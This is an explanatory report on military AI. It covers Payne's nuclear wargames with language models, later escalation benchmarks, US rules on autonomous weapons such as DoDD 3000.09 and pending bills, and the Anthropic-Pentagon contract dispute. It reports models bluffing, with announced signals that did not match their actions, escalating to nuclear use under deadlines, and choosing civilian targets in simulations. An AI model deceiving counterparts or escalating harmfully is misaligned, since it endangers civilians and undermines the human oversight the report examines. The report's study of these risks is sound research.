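Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, argued that this earlier work could not capture how reputations form over a long crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself. The two imaginary states resembled the Cold War superpowers, with one stronger in nuclear weapons and the other in conventional forces.

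Both sides moved at the same time. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced what it intended to do (the signal), and then separately chose what it would really do (the action). The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out attack on cities. Payne gave each option a hidden value, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. Comparing the signals with the actions showed how often a model bluffed.

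GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals about 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but its mid-level actions went further than it had signaled 70 percent of the time, so a rival who had learned to trust its signals early in a crisis would have been wrong to trust them later.

Payne also added accidents. Each nuclear move or threat had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended. This imitates an important danger in a flash war, since a system that detects an incoming missile can't determine whether anyone meant to fire it.

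In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets in the battle area. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. Some of the higher steps on Payne's ladder are threats, so the 95 percent may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to strategic nuclear war.

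Nuclear moves seldom made the other side back down. The opponent reduced its level of force after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory choice models made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

The models behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In nine games, they expected to have up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the briefing set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The results below exclude games that models played against themselves.

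| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents took advantage, but it escalated to the level of tactical nuclear use in every game that had one. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike. Its stated reason was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Opponents that had grown used to its caution did not anticipate this escalation.

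GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games, all of them among the eight with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce that pattern about 3 percent of the time, so the effect is probably real, at least in these scenarios. Claude's decline adds less evidence than it seems to, because it partly reflects the same games. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with a deadline.

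If the finding holds up, it matters for testing, because a military could find a model cautious in unhurried exercises and then use it in a crisis when an ultimatum is about to expire.

### Did the models escalate, or did the game?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a big enough lead won the game. The models saw the territory but not the severity values. Under these rules a concession nearly always loses territory, so it is less surprising that no model made one. In one game GPT-5.2 described itself as losing on "the only victory metric (territory)", which suggests that it was treating the crisis as a game to win.

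In addition, the accidents could only make an action more severe, never milder. A critique posted on an online forum, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 of them in the 21 games and objects that Payne's totals include the results. It also notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or anything above it in at most 11 percent of its actions. Payne's 95 percent describes the same games, but it counts every game in which either side crossed that threshold at least once. With two players and an average of almost 16 turns, each game had about 31 chances for this to happen.

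The briefings were alarming too. In the scenario where Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, the briefing stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from that of the stories, because every scenario with a deadline also had its own story.

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report a small test that points the same way in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war in the first version and again in the second, in which one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and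 the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say the results cannot settle whether escalation comes from the models or from the games. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing only the goals and how the players choose moves.

A game's results also depend on how it decides what each move achieves. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) replayed 378 player actions with the same dice rolls but had AI referees judge them again. Between 3 and 6 percent of the outcomes changed when a referee could only adjust a target taken from a rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 percent when the referee set the target freely. This is a bigger concern for Rivera's simulations, in which a model made up the consequences, than for Payne's, which used fixed rules.

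These objections weaken the claim that language models inherently tend toward nuclear war, but the rules can't explain everything in Payne's results. Under the same scoring, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, while two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh. Each model's style also stayed much the same whichever country it played.

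If models escalate mainly when given a goal and a deadline, that is not very reassuring, because a headquarters would normally provide both. An officer who asks for a plan to retake an island before Friday creates conditions closer to Payne's games with deadlines than to League and Dawson's first test.

A more serious limitation is that none of these games tested speed. The models took turns, and a person could have read every move before it took effect, so we can't learn from the games whether people could intervene in time. The games do provide some evidence of how strongly a model responds to a provocation, which corresponds to the gain in the boat example.

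### Tests of newer models

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than Payne's, so sample size is no longer the main problem. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every version five times. In the escalation scenarios, models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

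Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers recommending either threats or use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Telling GPT-5.2 that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was an option raised its share by only about 4 percentage points. GPT-5.2 changed far more under deadlines in Payne's games, which suggests that the back-and-forth, the scoring or the deadline caused most of that change.

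A 2 percent chance of nuclear use per decision may still be high in a long crisis. If two sides each made 20 such decisions, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one use would be about 55 percent. This is only an illustration, because real decisions depend on earlier ones, but it shows why a model can look safer when tested on single questions than in a game with many decisions.

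The answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the differences between countries may be appropriate, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. They did not have human experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether people would have been more restrained or more consistent.

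Models can also make bad choices well below the nuclear level. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice of supplier could affect how many civilians it puts at risk. The average civilian harm the models accepted also rose, from 16.5 on Drinkall's scale in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These were general-purpose models, and a military version with a no-strike list and legal checks might do better.

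### Who would let a chatbot decide?

No government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but adds that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. A leader who rejects a model's first choice may still pick from the other options it lists. If those options are all threats, as Payne's results suggest they might be, the leader has to think of a concession unaided, and automation bias makes that less likely.

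Testing how AI advice affects escalation requires war games with human players. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University, human players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. The designers gave the AI a model of Russian priorities, including limits on escalation, and found that it could keep up the pressure on the human players. This is useful for training officers, but a test of AI advice would give some teams an AI adviser and others none, and compare how far each team escalates.

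### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the one area where the United States and China have both publicly endorsed human control. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was a political commitment that did not provide for inspections or define control. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some such promise.

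The status of the 2024 statement became less clear after the American presidency changed hands. In September 2026, Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey wrote to President Donald Trump, asking him to obtain a commitment from Xi that humans would control nuclear launches, a principle they described as existing American policy (The Hitavada, *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers*, 2026). They apparently did not think the 2024 statement had settled the matter. When Xi visited the White House later that month, he called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

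Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He also said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

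The agreement between Trump and Xi goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves sixty targets in an hour is involved, even though each decision gets only about a minute on average. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

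An agreement of this kind may be easier to reach than a traditional arms treaty. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests there may be more room for cooperation on AI in nuclear matters than on other nuclear or AI issues. One likely reason is that leaders give up very little by promising to keep the launch decision, since few want to give it away. But a promise they would have kept anyway reduces the danger less than one that changes their plans.

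Human control of the launch also doesn't cover most of the process leading up to it. A president would probably have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and would rely on other people and computers to judge whether the warning was real. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting its command networks includes nuclear command and communications, and gives AI a central role in interpreting incoming data. If the software reports an attack with high confidence, a president with six minutes to decide would have little independent information to use.

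Some strategists see an advantage in removing people from the decision to retaliate. A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it, because its leader might decide not to retaliate. Automating retaliation removes that choice. Payne cites a study by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who tested this idea by asking British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that automated nuclear threats could be more credible than ordinary ones and make people more willing to back down.

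A more credible threat can make a country less safe. Suppose a crisis carries a 2 percent risk that the rival will attack, and an automated threat cuts that risk to 1 percent. The threat reduces the overall danger only if the system's risk of launching by mistake during the crisis is below 1 percent. No one can measure such a risk from experience, and the system would also have to avoid launching by mistake during the years without a crisis.

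In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. It reportedly kept a few officers in the launch chain. Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not have made Soviet threats more credible at the time. Its main benefit may have been that Soviet leaders were less afraid of losing their chance to retaliate and so had a reason to wait when a warning was uncertain.

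The British survey measured how people respond to an automated threat, but another automated system might respond differently. In Payne's games, only 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" led the opponent to step down on the next turn. In the game between two copies of Claude, both sides found each other's threats highly credible, and both escalated quickly. One game proves little, but it gives a state that wants to automate its threats a reason to consider whether a person or another automated system will be responding to them.

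## US rules on human judgment and what they leave out

American leaders have promised human control over nuclear launches. The main American rule for other weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), is vaguer. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

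The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where a weapon operates. A ship's crew might exercise that judgment by writing an engagement rule days before an attack, while an operator might need to confirm each target for a drone over a town.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Pentagon officials sometimes describe it differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026) quotes one official as saying the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The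 directive contains no such rule, and the statement is also wrong about practice, since a Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without anyone approving the shot.

### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

A weapon that selects its own targets normally needs two rounds of approval from senior officials. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before the military fields it, the policy chief, the acquisition chief and the vice chairman must approve it again.

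In the first round, the officials check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will stop or request the operator's input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. In the second round, they look at test results, training, a full legal review, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. A drone approved for hunting missile launchers needs a new review if engineers later add trucks to its target library and officials consider the change substantial.

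Many systems never go through this process.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Is there a senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects its own targets in a search area | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle its operator marked | Yes | No |
| Automatic gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles while operators supervise | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapon that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | Yes | No |
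| Land mine or cyberweapon | No | No |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | No | No |

The exemption for the ship's gun covers supervised weapons that defend people or vehicles against "materiel targets" (equipment). This makes sense when a crew has only 27 seconds to stop an attack, but a jet presumably counts as materiel even with a pilot inside. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 were defensive weapons of this general kind.

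Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing rules and allow for human judgment, and officials have to document why each one is exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but this waiver does not cover testing or the rule on human judgment.

Outsiders can't tell how well these rules work. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

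### The software the directive leaves out

Suppose a drone searches a forest and picks one launcher to attack. Before a unit can use it in combat, four senior officials, in two overlapping groups of three, must examine its design. No such review applies to the language model in the earlier example, which listed sixty launcher sites that an officer approved in an hour. If both systems are wrong 5 percent of the time, the drone has a 5 percent chance of hitting the wrong thing, while the list leads to three wrong strikes on average.

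The directive relies on the officer to catch those errors. That was reasonable in 2012, when the Pentagon wrote the first version and was mainly worried about weapons that malfunction. The directive still reflects this concern in its definition of an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. By all accounts, the missiles that hit the school in Minab went where planners had sent them. The mistake was in the target record, so testing the Tomahawk would not have revealed it.

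Other rules do cover targeting software. Officers who use it must obey the law of war and their rules of engagement. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive quotes, call for AI with well-defined uses and methods that staff can audit. But they do not require senior officials to approve a program before a headquarters starts using it.

Just Security points out that it is unclear where AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps, belong in the directive's categories. An agent might find a launcher in radar images and send its position to a drone, which flies there and attacks. If no person selected the target, the agent and the drone together have selected and engaged it without human intervention. The Pentagon could treat the pair as one autonomous weapon, which would trigger a senior review, or as a planning tool and an ordinary munition, which would not.

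### What testers have to establish

The directive requires several kinds of testing for the weapons it covers. Engineers verify that the software meets its specification and validate that it suits the weapon's purpose. They also measure the weapon's performance in developmental tests. Military crews use it in operational tests, under realistic conditions and against an opponent who adapts. If the weapon is a drone that searches for launchers, the opposing team might hang nets over trucks, park buses next to launchers or jam the data link.

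Testers also have to track the weapon's "operating states", such as searching, following and attacking, and the transitions between them. Suppose an update allows a drone that has lost its marked target to start searching again. The change may take only a few lines of code, but it turns a weapon that attacks the target an operator chose into one that can select a target without the operator. Under the directive, the Pentagon's testing office can order extra tests of each new state, and may require a new operational test of the whole weapon if the transitions change.

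The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Whatever level officials choose, showing that errors are rare requires a large number of tests. If a recognition model correctly ignores *n* vehicles in a row, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of false alarms is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 200, they therefore need about 600 vehicles without a mistake. They need about 60,000 to show that it is below one in 20,000, which is roughly the rate at which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. No test range has that many vehicles, so testers have to use recordings and simulations for most of them. The estimate also holds only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test, and engineers who retrain the model may have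 to start the count again.

The director of operational test and evaluation is responsible for checking this work, and the director's office sets testing standards and approves the test plans of major programs. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

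The armed services run most tests themselves, so testing continues despite these cuts, but fewer people can challenge a service's results without having a stake in its program. The Army failed to act on its own Patriot test results, which suggests why independent reviewers matter.

### The changes of 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9 lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which Department of War staff must eliminate "blockers". It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the research chief, with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but the board's authority could extend to it because the directive is department policy, not law. The research chief is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so the same person could be responsible for both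 applying the review and waiving it.

Two of the strategy's seven lead projects bear on human judgment. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to "discover, test, and scale" ways of fighting with AI and against it. Under the directive, a swarm that selects its own targets needs senior review only before formal development and fielding, and experiments do not count as fielding. Units could therefore try out such a swarm before any senior official had reviewed it, which is sensible on a test range but riskier in a war zone.

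The other project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". If people still select and strike targets, as the department says they will, the directive does not apply to these agents. The strategy also required new contract language letting the department put AI to "any lawful use", which led to the dispute with Anthropic.

In April the military approved a new joint targeting doctrine, the guidance that staff from all the services follow when they choose and strike targets. Bloomberg reported in June that the doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person would then be "on the loop", monitoring the system, instead of "in the loop", approving each action. How much this matters depends on the action. The quoted phrase could cover software that redirects a satellite without human approval, which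 saves time at little risk, but it could also cover software that sends a strike order without human approval.

The third change came on June 5, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In it, he ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. No revised version was publicly available in early December, so the 2023 text was still the latest public one. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

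The memorandum suggests what a revision might contain. It requires AI to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop would satisfy that definition, and so might someone who learned of a mistaken strike only afterwards and corrected the software. But the memorandum also calls for "rigorous" testing and holds commanders accountable for lawful use. It orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, which could cover targeting software even if the new directive does not.

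### What Congress has done

Congress can make rules that the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive, and so far it has passed a modest one. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any waiver under Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

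The law also applies to any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by issuing a new version. But members of Congress may learn of a waiver only after a month of fighting. If the new version required fewer reviews, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices, even though more weapons were entering use without a review.

The House Armed Services Committee has proposed closing the gap for software. Its version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon write rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists operational planning, target development and matching weapons to targets among the uses covered. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington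 think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". He thinks conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many planners with different expertise, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision.

Such rules could help somewhat in a case like Minab. Testers could add records they knew were outdated to a copy of the target database, then count how many of those sites the software still recommended and how many the staff removed. But the House text largely lets the Pentagon decide what the rules contain, so the Pentagon could meet the requirement with much weaker rules.

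The Senate Armed Services Committee's version is more specific. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to allow supervision and intervention, to have a fail-safe for manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators have lacked such records in several of the cases described earlier. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would not prohibit its use for choosing nuclear targets. Alongside these limits, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and recommends a command for robotic systems much like the one Hegseth announced in September.

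Much of the committee's language follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would go further than the directive in some respects. It would require people to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, which would make a human on the loop the legal minimum for most of them. Approvals would expire after three years. The Pentagon could use a weapon without continuous human monitoring only if the defense secretary had found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee had objected within 30 days.

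The bill is looser in other respects. The research chief, whose job includes getting AI into use quickly, would run the reviews and consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before a weapon is fielded. The policy chief would lose the power to block a weapon.

The bill is also unclear about software. It extends the review to any "artificial intelligence capability", a term it does not define but which seems broad enough to include a program that proposes targets. Yet its exceptions, most of them copied from the directive, include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could cite that line to exempt the same program. The bill's risk categories rank weapons by the danger to human life, but AI capabilities by whether they use private data or whether their failure would endanger the mission. If software misidentified a school as a barracks, the danger to the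 pupils would not by itself put the software in the higher category.

None of these proposals had become law by December 9. The House passed its version of the defense bill 216 to 212 in July, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Negotiators from the two chambers then tried to agree on a common text. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language, but the House introduced a different bill within hours. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes Politico's report that it was unclear what caused the split or how the chambers would resolve it.

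The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the testing office's deputy directors and on an alternative testing pathway for some programs. The Senate committee's leaders did not mention the AI rules when they released their version of the bill. Any of those rules could change or be dropped until both chambers pass the same bill.

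### Do the rules cost lives?

The administration argues that too much caution also harms people. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept advanced tools from troops, and says AI can protect those troops and reduce harm to civilians. Hegseth makes the same argument more bluntly in his January strategy. The argument is strongest for defensive weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November memo aimed at the Pentagon's long approval processes for weapons that shoot down drones. If such a weapon would save two soldiers a month and its approval takes nine months longer than it should, the delay leads to 18 deaths that no investigator will trace to a rule. A friendly-fire incident, by contrast, leads to an inquiry and may end someone's career, so officials have a personal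 reason to be too careful.

The memorandum also has support outside the administration. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that has warned about enemies exploiting autonomous weapons, welcomed it. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* praises it for modernizing defense and intelligence institutions. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months, which is a good argument for the yearly reviews.

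Directive 3000.09 is a poor example of a rule whose delays lead to deaths. Supervised weapons that defend bases against drones are already exempt from its senior review, as is all planning software. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons when the need is urgent. Slow contracts, security approvals and testing may well have delayed useful tools, but rewriting the directive's review process would do little to speed up most of these. The change would most affect offensive weapons that choose their own targets, where the military has less experience and mistakes are more likely to kill bystanders.

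Critics worry that a hurried revision could remove safeguards. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that American forces depend on bases in other countries, whose governments could close them after an accident. An enemy could therefore trick a poorly tested weapon into attacking local civilians to get the Americans expelled. Gallego also asked what would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support software. NOTUS reported later that month that Hegseth's office had not yet replied.

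Horowitz is less worried about the revision, but he told NOTUS that Congress could help by putting into law the human role in decisions about force. William Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, also favors oversight of targeting software. But he warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls could cause missed opportunities unless officials loosen them as the software improves.

The two sides are partly arguing about different systems. For a weapon that protects soldiers under daily attack, nine months of review might lead to more deaths than it prevents. A headquarters that waits nine months for better targeting software can keep using its existing methods, and the people most at risk from the software's mistakes are usually civilians in another country. The case for a thorough review is therefore stronger for the software, which the directive doesn't cover.

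The Pentagon could test its claim about delay by publishing how long senior reviews take and how many weapons have waited for one. Congress should already have some of the evidence in the waiver notices sent to its committees. If the committees have received few notices, either the review has seldom delayed an urgently needed weapon or officials have not used the waiver that the directive allows.

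## Limits set by AI suppliers and international talks

Directive 3000.09 does not cover targeting software, but the companies that make the language models inside that software can set conditions when they sell them. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on two conditions, and the Pentagon labeled the company a security risk. Governments were also discussing limits on autonomous weapons that would apply to all armed forces, and in November they postponed the hardest questions.

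### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of the dispute. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

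In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

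On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that these threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential.

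Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he wrote that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making such systems more reliable.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban. The bombing of Iran began the following day, and Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven.

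Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract on March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation.

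### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, Lin ruled that the designation did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

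The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's use of the law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reasoning that the law covers deception but not a supplier that openly enforces its terms, because it lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage".

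The two courts also focused on different versions of Claude. In California, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model it had already delivered. The appeals court was more concerned about future models, since the Pentagon will want them and Anthropic decides how to train them. Judge Gregory Katsas had raised this at the May hearing, saying that in three months AI would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

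Katsas has a point, but this risk is much easier to manage than a shutdown during a battle. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. If a new version refused too many requests, they could keep the old one while they looked for a replacement. Testing would be less likely to catch a behavior that appeared only in rare conditions, though this is true of any supplier's model.

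On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defense work, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

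### What the other suppliers accepted

xAI, Elon Musk's company, accepted "all lawful use" of its Grok model on classified systems even before Anthropic's deadline, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of the deadline, and Google followed in late April. By May, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, as Fortune (2026) reported.

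OpenAI calls its agreement stricter than Anthropic's, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clauses. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, this exception may rule out very little. OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the published wording dates the directive only in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

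The reported wording of Google's contract covers more uses. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, it states that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight and control. The Pentagon's directive leaves out target selection when software only advises. However, the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

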